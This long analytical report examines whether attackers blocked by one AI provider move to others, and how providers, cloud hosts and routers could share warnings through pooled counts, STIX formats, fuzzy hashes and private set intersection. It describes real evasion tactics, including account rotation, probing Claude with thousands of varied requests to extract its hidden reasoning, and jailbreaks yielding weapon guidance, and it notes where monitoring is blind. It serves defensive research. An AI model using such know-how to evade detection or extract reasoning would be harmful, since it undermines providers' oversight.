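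The Kenyan case is less clear. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its platform, meaning a return to a kind of abuse that OpenAI had already acted against. Anthropic then found an actor using Claude to write batches of exactly 50 social media posts, many of them praising Kenya's energy minister, and telling it to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. The actor may have come to Claude after OpenAI acted against it, or may have used both companies' models all along. Anthropic did not say when the activity on Claude began, and the word "recidivist" implies that the actor had gone back to OpenAI.

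Blocked attackers often return to the same company. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of Claude accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

It makes sense that Alibaba and Zhipu reacted differently. A ban makes a model harder to reach but leaves its answers just as useful, so an attacker with spare accounts has good reason to return. Fable's safeguards made its answers less useful, which new accounts could not fix. If this pattern holds, bans will displace fewer attacks than safeguards built into a model's service, but two cases are weak evidence for it.

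Some switching happens automatically. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported that when a provider tries to block Chinese companies' systems, the systems switch to another access route, such as a developer's own API, a cloud host or a router. A request that fails at Anthropic's API and succeeds through a cloud host has changed provider, even if the same Claude model answers it. The agencies did not publish how often this happens or how often it ends with another developer's model.

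The evidence shows one well-documented move to another developer after a block, one possible move, and an unknown number of automatic changes of route. We know of so few partly because such moves are hard to observe. Anthropic knew about Zhipu's move because the company kept using Claude, but an attacker who leaves entirely looks the same to Anthropic as one who gives up.

### Whether attacks increase elsewhere

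Anthropic's new safeguards created a natural test of whether attackers move between providers. On 12 October 2026 the company announced that the safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted by attackers trying to copy Claude by 90% to 99%, The Straits Times reported in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It had also limited persistent abusers' usage, charged them for blocked queries and turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune.

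If most of that demand moved, OpenAI, Google and the cloud hosts should have seen a large jump in distillation at about the same time. The reports on Anthropic's announcement contain no figures from other companies. Anthropic's percentage measures how much the attackers obtained, which could have fallen sharply even if they tried just as often. The announcement is strong evidence that one provider can protect itself, but it doesn't show what happened to the others.

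A rise in attacks that use cheap open models or resold access would not show whether attackers move between providers either. Attackers whom the large providers had shut out would probably turn to these options, but the same rise would occur without displacement if open models had become good and cheap enough to attract new attackers. Resold access is also often access to the leading developers' own models.

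Attackers who run a downloaded model are especially hard to count, because they no longer appear in any provider's records. A consultant in Bamako used Claude to design a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended the design work but could not affect the platform. The Frontier Model Forum's director told a House subcommittee, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), that openly released copies of American models let malicious actors use those models' capabilities without worrying about safeguards. A simultaneous fall in attacks at every provider could mean that attackers had given up or that they had all started using such a model.

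### Displacement in crime research

Criminologists have studied the same question for decades and have much better data. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, a benefit that spread to places or targets without the new protection, in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed them to estimate the overall effect, when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

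A 2011 review by Bowers and colleagues examined police work concentrated in small areas and also found that neighbouring areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

The 26% is the share of observations in which displacement appeared, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. The Mexican study of hidden car trackers did measure how much crime moved, and estimated it at 18% of the reduction. Most evaluations look for displaced crime nearby, so they can miss offenders who travel further or switch to a different crime. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that crime always moves when one target is better protected, but it gives a less reliable estimate of how much moves.

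Displacement is likely to be greater among online attackers, who can change models far more easily than a burglar can change neighbourhoods. One provider's defences may also do less to protect others. Neighbours of a protected area benefit partly because offenders don't know where the protection ends, but an attacker can find out with a few test requests whether an AI model is protected. Zhipu's employees compared safeguards before they moved.

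The difference may be smaller for distillation. One Chinese developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find which ones would reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both built systems that relied on a weakness in how Claude handled its hidden reasoning. This work loses much of its value at another company, just as a burglar's local knowledge does in another town. Developers who distill models also care more than scammers about having the best model.

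The crime figures are therefore probably too low for attackers who need only a competent model, such as the author of the Kenyan posts. They could be about right for an attacker who has invested in copying one company's model, at least until a defence as effective as Anthropic's in October makes that investment worthless.

### What it would take to measure displacement

The quantity to measure is simple. Suppose that provider A hardens and loses some attempted attacks, while other providers see more than they otherwise would have. Then

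share displaced = extra attempts at other providers ÷ attempts that A lost.

If attempts at provider A fall from 1,000 a week to 400, and those at B and C together rise from 500 to 650, the share that moved is 150 ÷ 600, or 25%. Both changes have to be measured against what would have happened anyway. For distillation attacks, that correction could be larger than the effect, because the traffic Anthropic detected grew about twelvefold between its two disclosures.

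The counts must cover all attempts, including successful ones, and not only bans. This is harder for AI companies than for the police, because victims report many burglaries but nobody reports a distillation campaign to a provider that has failed to notice it. A weakly defended provider may therefore record few attacks because its detection is poor, and displaced attacks would be most likely to go unnoticed there. Researchers could reduce the problem by applying the same detection method to every company's stored traffic from before and after the change.

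They would also have to choose a unit for counting attacks. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, all for one organisation. If it left Claude, the count would fall by millions if the unit were exchanges, by thousands if it were accounts, and by one if it were organisations.

No single company has all the data needed to tell whether attackers move between providers. Each developer has records of its own service. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but its records cannot show where the account holders went next. Cloud hosts have data on requests to the models they serve, but CNAS notes that when a campaign is spread over several hosts, each has only a fragment of the evidence. Routers may have the most direct evidence of switching, since their logs can show that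 one provider refused a customer's request and another accepted it. There are no usage records to collect for models that people download and run privately.

To follow individual attackers, the companies would have to match their records of the same actor, and Anthropic labels actors with its own internal numbers. But they could roughly estimate the total effect without matching records, by comparing weekly counts of distillation attempts at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the large cloud hosts from the months before and after Anthropic introduced its new safeguards. The counts would show whether a fall at one company coincided with a rise at the others, and the companies could compare them without revealing customers' names.

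## What each company can see of an attack

When an attacker spreads a campaign across several companies, each company sees only part of it. What a company can learn from its part depends on where it sits between the attacker and the model.

CNAS maps the parties through which a distillation request can pass. They are developers, cloud hosts, commercial routers, routers that users run on their own computers, resellers, and the Chinese developers who want the answers. CNAS also sorts the traces of a campaign into four kinds of signal:

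- **Prompt signals** are what the user asks for and what the model answers.
- **Identity signals** include the account, email address, payment card and access key.
- **Network signals** show where a request comes from and whether that fits the account's registered location.
- **Behaviour signals** appear over time, such as the volume of requests or the same template in many accounts.

| Party | Prompts and answers | Identity | Network origin | Behaviour over time |
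|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on its own service | Yes | The account holder | Back to the last intermediary | On its own service |
| Developer, when a cloud host runs its model | Usually not | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Usage figures, if the host shares them |
| Cloud host | Yes | The account holder | Back to the last intermediary | On its own cloud |
| Commercial router | Yes | Its own customer | Yes | Across the providers it uses |
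| Reseller that forwards requests | Yes | Its own customer | Yes | Across its own customers |
| Reseller that only sells credentials | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Attacker, including any router it runs itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | The whole campaign |

### Who knows what, and who has a reason to act

Developers see nearly everything that happens on their own services. They also have the strongest reason to act against copying, because they lose more by helping a competitor than they earn from the copyist's fees. But a developer's records cover only its own service, and an account holder may be a front for someone else.

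Cloud hosts see just as much of the traffic to the models they run, but have less at stake. Their business doesn't depend on one model staying ahead, and they earn money from offering a wide choice. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure sell open-weight models from the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude. CNAS adds that a host's security, safety and sales teams may each have part of the evidence, and that its contract with a developer may leave unclear whether the host or the developer should stop a campaign.

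A commercial router usually sends requests under its own name, so a cloud host or developer sees the router as the customer. The router knows who the real customer is but has no duty to tell anyone, and it earns money by passing on as many requests as possible. OpenRouter offers a setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but users choose whether to switch it on. CNAS thinks routers could have an incentive to cooperate, because they would have little to sell without access to American models. The strength of that incentive depends on whether developers are willing to cut a router off.

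When attackers run the routing software themselves, no outside company has a record that links the requests. Some resellers have such a record, because they forward their customers' requests and can read them, but their business is to hide those customers. CloseAI claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. If that is true, American developers could learn from its customer list who is behind some of the requests they receive, which they can hardly establish from their own records. CNAS also cites a congressional finding that CloseAI and another large reseller route traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and Chinese law obliges both carriers to cooperate with the security services.

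The company that runs a model receives the prompts even when they come through an intermediary, such as a router or reseller, because the model needs them to answer. But often only the intermediary knows who sent them.

### Claude on Amazon's cloud

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request goes to AWS. AWS copies each model developer's models into accounts that AWS staff operate and the developer can't access, so the developer can't read the logs, prompts or answers. CNAS quotes AWS's guarantee that inputs and outputs "are not shared with any model providers". This lets a bank use Claude without showing Anthropic its documents, but it also prevents Anthropic from seeing an abuser's prompts.

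AWS's service terms from spring 2026 allow it to tell a developer about a customer's use of the developer's model, provided it leaves out the content. In an earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also reserved the right to share figures from its automatic filters. Anthropic could learn from such figures that the filters were flagging more Claude traffic on Bedrock, but not whether the prompts matched those of a campaign on its own service. In June 2026 AWS added a right to tell Anthropic about metadata in requests from products such as Claude Code, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The stated purpose is to attribute usage to products, not to find abuse.

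That same month, AWS briefly dropped its usual promise for one group of models. Customers had to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days and that people could review it. AWS had kept the data itself for every earlier model on Bedrock.

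AWS has since reversed this. Its *Data retention* now describes the sharing option as a legacy setting that does not send content to Anthropic for abuse detection, and AWS's own staff do any reviewing. In September, ConductAtlas recorded that AWS had removed its wording about customers' consent to such transfers, though the removal alone could mean that AWS no longer needed consent.

Under the current rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and searches it automatically. AWS staff may look at anything the search flags. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only flagged traffic. It doesn't give the stored text to Anthropic or OpenAI. AWS can therefore find a suspicious pattern on Bedrock, but it can't tell whether the pattern matches accounts Anthropic has banned elsewhere unless Anthropic describes them.

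The 30-day rule doesn't apply to Claude models released before Fable 5, so Bedrock customers can still have AWS keep none of their traffic to those models. An attacker who moves to an older model, as Zhipu did with Opus 4.6, may therefore also leave less of a record.

AWS also exempts eligible business customers from the rule until the end of 2026, while Anthropic and the cloud hosts introduce a replacement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search those records for serious misuse and stolen credentials, then send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This works well for a bank that doesn't know a thief is using its account, but it gives Anthropic's investigators less material to connect with attacks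 on other customers. In the meantime, under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the real-time filters and the company's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, including that of exempt customers.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic processes that platform's data outside AWS's systems, so Bedrock's separation doesn't apply there. AWS's terms also let the two companies exchange information about accounts and usage. Anthropic therefore sees the prompts of a business that uses Claude through this platform but not those of one that uses the same model through Bedrock, even though both pay through AWS.

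### Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google lets outside developers see more of how their most capable models are used. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google logs all prompts and responses for models it classes as "Advanced AI" and keeps them for up to 30 days. The class includes every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, as well as OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Both Google and the developers use automated tools to search the logs for abuse. Customers can ask for an exemption, which the developer must approve.

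It isn't clear how much of this material leaves Google. Google Cloud says customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must allow it to share the data with Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs there.

Google limits what it can see of customers' use of most of its Gemini models. It may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. So a company that both develops a model and hosts it in its own cloud can lack records of what some customers did with it.

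Microsoft treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in opposite ways. When customers use OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft does not share their prompts or the models' answers with OpenAI. Microsoft's own systems look for repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, first by software and then, if necessary, by staff. Approved customers can have human review and the storage of data for it turned off, although automated checks may continue.

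When customers buy Claude through Microsoft, Microsoft bills them but Anthropic runs the service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lets customers choose between Azure's computers and Anthropic's for some models, but Anthropic processes the prompts in both cases. Even when the text stays on Azure, Anthropic stores filter scores and identifiers on its own systems.

| How the customer reaches the model | Who runs the service | What the developer can see |
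|---|---|---|
| Claude directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | All four kinds of signal |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Prompts, answers, account and usage data |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Usage information without prompts or answers |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google | Logs, at least through automated tools |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Prompts, answers and usage data |
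| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Usage information without prompts or answers |

CNAS warned that developers may have little or no view of what customers do on a cloud host. This is true of Bedrock and of OpenAI's models on Azure, but developers can see more of what customers do with Claude on Microsoft's platform and with the newest models on Google's. Contracts set this limit, and companies can change them within months, as AWS did twice in 2026. US law on disclosing customers' data also limits some exchanges.

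### Why the length of the record matters

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule to catch misuse that shows only across many requests, such as espionage and extortion campaigns.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, make a similar argument about misuse that a person spreads over separate conversations. Each part can look harmless, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time may flag none of them. Their detector keeps a running record of what each user has obtained from the model. They argue that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking pieces will matter. If so, a host that deletes the text and keeps only its filters' scores may lose the evidence it needs.

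Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker uses only one account, and left activity across several accounts to future work. The distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts. Detecting such campaigns requires records that cover many accounts as well as a longer period, and if the accounts are at different providers, no single company has all of those records.

### What companies gain by pooling their counts

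An attack can be inconspicuous at every host and still stand out in the total. Suppose four cloud hosts each receive an average of 10,000 requests of a certain type per day, with a standard deviation of 200, so each host's count is within 200 of the average on about two days in three. A campaign then adds 1,200 requests a day, spread evenly, or 300 at each host.

Each host sees traffic 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Traffic is at least that high by chance on about 1 day in 15, so no host has much reason to investigate.

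When the hosts add up their counts, the excess is four times as large, but the noise only doubles, because a busy day at one host often coincides with a quiet day at another. If the fluctuations are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √4 × 200 = 400. The excess is now 1,200 ÷ 400 = 3.0 standard deviations, which happens by chance only about 1 time in 740. In general, if each of n hosts sees an excess of z standard deviations, then

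pooled excess = z × √n.

A joint alarm reduces false alarms. A host that investigated every day at or above 1.5 would have about 24 false alarms a year, or nearly 100 for all four hosts. A joint alarm set at 3.0 would go off by mistake about once every two years. Either alarm would catch the campaign on about half the days it ran. A single host could avoid false alarms by setting its threshold at 3.0, but it would then notice the campaign on only 1 day in 15.

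The same arithmetic applies to time. One host with an excess of 1.5 every day reaches 3.0 after four days, if the daily fluctuations are independent. With 30 days of records, a daily excess of only 0.55 reaches 3.0. A longer record can partly replace one covering more hosts, but the attacker keeps collecting answers while the record grows.

#### What weakens the result

Independent noise is the most doubtful assumption. When a popular new model comes out, legitimate traffic may rise at all four hosts on the same day. If the fluctuations at every pair of hosts have a correlation of ρ, the pooled excess is

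3.0 ÷ √(1 + 3ρ).

A correlation of 0.2 lowers it to about 2.4, which happens by chance about 1 time in 110. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1.9, which happens by chance about 1 time in 35, and with perfect correlation the hosts gain nothing. The hosts can't simply subtract the rise they share, because a campaign spread evenly over all four also produces a shared rise.

Pooling can also hide a campaign concentrated on one host. If all 1,200 requests went to one host, that host would see an excess of 6.0, while the pooled figure would still be 3.0. A host that receives more than half of the campaign can see it more clearly in its own data than the group can in the pooled data, so the hosts would need to keep their own alarms as well.

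Large differences in noise cause a similar problem. If one host's standard deviation were 600 instead of 200, the pooled excess would fall to 1.7 standard deviations. Leaving that host out would raise it to 2.6, even though the count would omit a quarter of the campaign. A sensible system would give less noisy hosts more weight.

The hosts must also measure the same thing. AWS stores all traffic for some Claude models but only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, and Microsoft reviews samples. One company may count requests while another counts tokens or accounts. If they added these figures together, the total might jump only because one of them had adjusted its filter.

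The calculation also assumes that the hosts already know which type of request to count. If they tracked 1,000 types at once, a joint alarm set at 3.0 would produce more than one false alarm a day. That is far fewer than the 67 a day that each host would get at 1.5, but still a lot of work for investigators. A specific clue, such as a payment card that a banned attacker used, narrows the search much faster, but only if the company that found it tells the others.

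## How a warning passes from one provider to another

Suppose provider A finds 300 accounts sending variations of one prompt, which asks A's model to explain its reasoning on programming problems. The accounts share 12 payment cards and a few network addresses. A bans the accounts and wants to warn provider B. A's staff have to confirm what they found, remove customers' data, convert the rest to a format B's systems can read, and send it. B then has to compare the warning with its own records, decide what to do, and tell A the result. The warning can fail at any of these steps.

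### Detection and internal review

Simple rules, such as a limit on requests per hour, miss a campaign that stays under the limit in every account. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that combines several data streams covering different periods into one risk score for each case. Software looks for unusual behaviour, and experts decide how much weight to give each sign. The score made finding abuse ten times more effective.

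Whether B can use the warning also depends on how A links the accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens or network addresses, because these are harder to spread over many accounts than user names. B may find the same payment card in its own records, but it can't match A's account numbers to its own accounts.

Some warnings start with outsiders and get lost immediately. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe a jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025. The evidence included step-by-step guidance from the model on building a chemical weapon, but xAI sent only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks of this kind, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that don't clearly allow them to tell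 a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks in Fable 5 does allow this.

Once A has found the campaign, its analysts check that the accounts belong together, and its lawyers decide what the company may share. This can take longer than the attacker needs to move to another provider. NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* advises organisations to agree on sharing rules before an incident.

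A detailed warning also reveals how A detects attacks. NIST cautions that if the warning leaks, the attacker may respond with "threat shifting", which includes choosing a less protected target. A careless warning could therefore cause the displacement it was meant to prevent. A can also err by sending everything it has. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague sharing rules leave recipients with too many reports that lack context or clear relevance to their decisions.

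### Removing customer data

NIST recommends sharing indicators wherever possible and deleting personal details that don't help anyone investigate the threat. This is easy when the indicator is the fingerprint of a malicious file, which contains no personal details. But when one AI provider warns another, its best indicators are payment cards, email addresses and prompts, so deleting everything personal would remove most of the warning.

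A could replace each card number with a label, as long as the same card always gets the same label. NIST gives this advice for network addresses, because inconsistent replacement destroys the connections between records. With consistent labels, B can see that 300 accounts used 12 cards. But to search its own records for those cards, B still needs either the numbers or a fingerprint of them.

### Packaging and sending

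Security teams already have a common language for warnings, STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). It grew out of specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and the standards body OASIS (2021) published the current version as a standard, together with the transport protocol TAXII. A STIX message consists of linked objects, so a provider could send one for the campaign, one for each indicator and one for the suspected actor, and state how confident it is. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* sets out tests of whether one company's software can read another's messages.

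TAXII carries the message over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. According to OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII*, a server can group its contents for a particular set of trusted members, so A could offer one collection to all AI providers and another to only three of them. Many security teams also use MISP, an open-source platform that stores warnings as "events". The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists a companion library of standard descriptions, such as those of known threat actors, which users attach to events so that everyone uses the same names.

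Traffic Light Protocol labels set how widely recipients may share a warning. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the four basic labels, and CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* lists those four and a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the participants in the exchange |
| Amber+Strict | The participants' organisations |
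| Amber | The participants' organisations and their clients |
| Green | The wider community |
| Clear | Anyone |

Anyone who wants to share a warning more widely than its label allows needs the source's explicit permission. Plain amber is a poor choice for provider A's warning because it lets provider B pass the warning to its clients, who may include the attackers. The labels restrict who may see a warning but not how recipients use it, which is why the Frontier Model Forum's members have separate rules on use.

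MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by the US research organisation MITRE. It sorts attacks into tactics and techniques and includes countermeasures and real cases. A can refer to an entry instead of writing its own description. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly updates. The threat-intelligence company dogesec has shown that the entries also exist as STIX objects, so A can attach one to its warning. B can learn from the entry what kind of attack to expect, but the entry doesn't help B find the attack among millions of requests.

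MITRE also runs an exchange for anonymised reports of AI incidents. Its research centre for threat-informed defence (CTID, 2024) based the report format on STIX and added details that other companies would need, such as which AI components were affected and how the incident was detected.

### Where the formats fall short

A STIX indicator normally contains a pattern for software to look for, which works for a network address but not for a jailbreak. dogesec tried writing jailbreak prompts as STIX patterns and concluded that the approach fails, because a pattern stops matching as soon as the attacker rewords the prompt. The same prompt can also be harmless in one system and dangerous in another that can send emails or run programs.

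dogesec instead put a detection rule inside the STIX indicator. The rule, written for a tool called NOVA, combines keywords, similarity of meaning and the verdict of a language model. It survives rewording much better, but B needs NOVA to run it. In an earlier design, dogesec had also separated the prompt, which is a fact, from the intent behind it, which is a judgement that analysts may revise. Both designs go beyond standard STIX, and a recipient whose software doesn't know the additions may be unable to use them. OASIS drafted a policy for such additions in *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025).

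B also needs to know how serious a jailbreak is, but developers have graded jailbreaks by different and often secret standards. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it.

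Such a grade can become outdated. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest grade today. A warning should therefore give the date of the grade and the model it applies to. B may have to grade the jailbreak again, since it could be more severe on a more capable model.

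Behavioural patterns are hard to share because normal traffic differs between companies. A network address is the same everywhere, but 5,000 similar requests a day may be extraordinary at A and routine at a large router. A has to describe the pattern relative to its normal traffic, or send the detection method itself. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may leave even less to match. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that agents' failures often leave no signature. Krell thinks the most valuable reports would be of near misses, such as an agent that tested a boundary and failed, because companies never publish them.

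A dangerous capability hardly fits the formats. Suppose A's testers discover that its new model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in producing a pathogen. Other developers should know, because their next models may be able to do the same, but there is no attacker to name and no trace to look for. The OASIS test document covers objects for attackers, tools, malicious software and vulnerabilities, but none for what a model can do. A can write a free-text report for B's staff to read, but B's software can't act on it. The most useful attachment would be the test that revealed the capability, which B could run on its own model.

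### Comparing fingerprints instead of content

Companies can compare hashes to look for a shared attacker without showing each other their customers' data. A hash function turns any input into a short string of characters. The same input always produces the same string, a slightly different input produces a completely different one, and nobody can calculate the input from the string.

CNAS proposes that AI developers, cloud hosts and routers build a shared database of hashed signals, including suspicious prompts. The proposal follows the example of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which online platforms exchange hashes of terrorist images and videos. If several AI companies submitted the same or similar hashes, they would know a campaign was under way without disclosing what any customer wrote.

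Exact hashes work better for copied images than for prompts. Someone spreading a propaganda picture wants people to see that picture, so many copies of the file stay identical. Someone attacking an AI model cares only about the answer, so they can have another model reword the prompt a thousand times. Exact hashes can still catch a fixed template if A and B remove the changing part the same way before hashing, but only until the attacker rewrites the template.

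#### Fuzzy hashes for reworded prompts

A fuzzy hash gives similar inputs similar fingerprints. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, designed one for prompts at Microsoft. Their system first removes names, account numbers and other personal details. It then converts the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, 768 of them in one version, and keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The result is a string of 768 ones and zeros. Finally, the system flips some of them at random to make the original prompt harder to reconstruct. It leaves each digit unchanged with probability

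p = e^α ÷ (e^α + 1),

where a smaller α means more noise and more privacy. At α = 2, about 12% of the digits flip. The recipient counts the positions in which two fingerprints differ and treats a small difference as a match.

Gill and colleagues compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older kind of fuzzy hash that reflects a prompt's wording more than its meaning. Both worked almost perfectly when up to ten words in a prompt had changed. When a language model had paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false matches, where 1 is perfect.

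More privacy makes the fingerprints less useful. In a collection of 100,000 prompts, BinaryShield at α = 2 ranked the right prompt first in 79% of searches, compared with 85% for a method without privacy protection. At α = 1, in a collection half that size, the figure fell to 44%, and at α = 0.1 it was zero.

The protection is also weaker than it may appear, because the noise gives a formal guarantee for each digit separately and the possible losses of privacy add up over 768 digits. Gill and colleagues did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. They used only English prompts, with rewordings from a single language model. They also designed the system for separate services within one company, and competitors would have more reason to try to read each other's fingerprints.

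BinaryShield also produces false matches. The paraphrase test used equal numbers of attack pairs and unrelated pairs, and its results imply that BinaryShield wrongly matched about 8% of the unrelated ones. If that rate held for a log of 1,000,000 innocent prompts, one warning would match more than 80,000 of them. B could set a stricter limit, but it would then miss more reworded attacks. Alternatively, an analyst could check only the few closest matches.

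#### Private set intersection for cards and addresses

Payment card numbers and email addresses don't need fuzzy matching because they can be compared exactly, but people can guess them. Once someone knows the six digits that identify the bank, only nine digits of a 16-digit card number are left to guess, because the last is a check digit calculated from the others. A computer can hash all billion possibilities in moments and find the one that matches A's fingerprint.

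Private set intersection prevents this. In one common version, A hashes each card number x and raises the result to a secret power a, using a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly undo the step. B raises A's results to its own secret power b and returns them. B also sends the hashes of its own card numbers y raised to the power b, and A raises those to the power a. The final values agree,

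(H(x)^a)^b = (H(y)^b)^a,

only if x and y are the same card. A learns which cards are on both lists. It can't test guesses about B's other cards, because it doesn't know b.

This requires much more computation than comparing ordinary hashes, and both companies have to take part each time. The usual versions find only exact matches, so they don't help with reworded prompts. They also can't stop a dishonest participant from adding guessed card numbers to its own list before the exchange.

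### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose B has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. A's indicator catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent users. That seems very accurate, but there are so many innocent users that 0.1% of them is about 1,000 people. The share of flags that are right is

attackers flagged ÷ (attackers flagged + innocent users flagged) = 90 ÷ 1,090,

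or about 8%. If B banned every flagged account, it would ban 11 innocent users for each attacker.

Suppose B then applies a second, independent check, which 90% of the remaining attackers and 1% of the remaining innocent users fail.

| | Attackers | Innocent users | Share that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by A's indicator | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
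| Also flagged by the second check | 81 | about 10 | 89% |

B misses nine attackers it would otherwise have caught, but it avoids flagging about 990 innocent users. If an analyst needs 15 minutes per account, the first set of flags takes about 270 hours to review, almost seven working weeks for one person, and the second takes 23 hours.

The improvement depends on the second check being independent of the first. Suppose A's indicator is a network address that an attacker shares with a university. If B's second check is for traffic from an unusual location, it may flag the university's students for the same reason. If half of the innocent users failed it instead of 1%, about 500 of them would still be flagged, and only 14% of the flags would be correct. A check of payment records or of the prompts themselves would probably make different mistakes from the first.

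An indicator can also be less reliable at B than it was at A, so A may mislead B about how well it works even if A tested it honestly. If B had only 10 attackers among its 1,000,000 accounts, the same indicator would flag nine of them along with about 1,000 innocent users, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

Some innocent users are especially likely to be flagged. Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5 to block many harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. It also expects the filters to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. If A based its warning on blocked requests, the warning would include people doing their jobs, and B might not know who employs them or whether they have permission.

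### Acting on a warning and correcting it

B should therefore use a shared flag to open an investigation. NIST advises recipients to confirm that information is correct and relevant before acting on it, and to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing. In the example, a ban based on the first flag alone makes sense only if stopping one attacker is worth banning 11 innocent users. That trade-off is hard to defend when the attacker is copying a model's coding skills. When a flag concerns a pathogen, B may have to act before the investigation ends, but it can temporarily block requests about it and leave the rest of the account working.

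A mistaken warning can do more harm to users when many providers act on it. A wrongly banned customer can normally go to a competitor, but if every provider bans whoever appears on a shared list, one mistake at provider A can shut a person or small business out of all the leading models.

A ban is hard to appeal if B relied only on A's word. The customer may have no account with A, and a red label can prevent B from repeating what A told it. If A shared hashes, B may know only that two fingerprints matched. B can review an appeal properly if it based the ban on evidence from its own records, which its staff can check again. A should give each warning a reference number and keep the evidence behind it, so that B can ask A to review a disputed case.

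When A discovers a mistake in a warning, STIX lets it send a corrected version or revoke the original. A can also give an indicator an end date, which suits a network address that may belong to someone else next month. A correction or revocation needs to reach everyone who acted on the warning. If B has passed the warning on to another company, A may not know, so B has to pass on the correction as well.

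STIX also lets B disagree with A's assessment or report a "sighting", meaning that B found the indicator in its own records. BinaryShield's design would return only the number of matches, so A would learn how far the campaign has spread without B identifying anyone. A result of zero is harder to interpret, because the attackers may never have used B, or B may keep too few records to find them.

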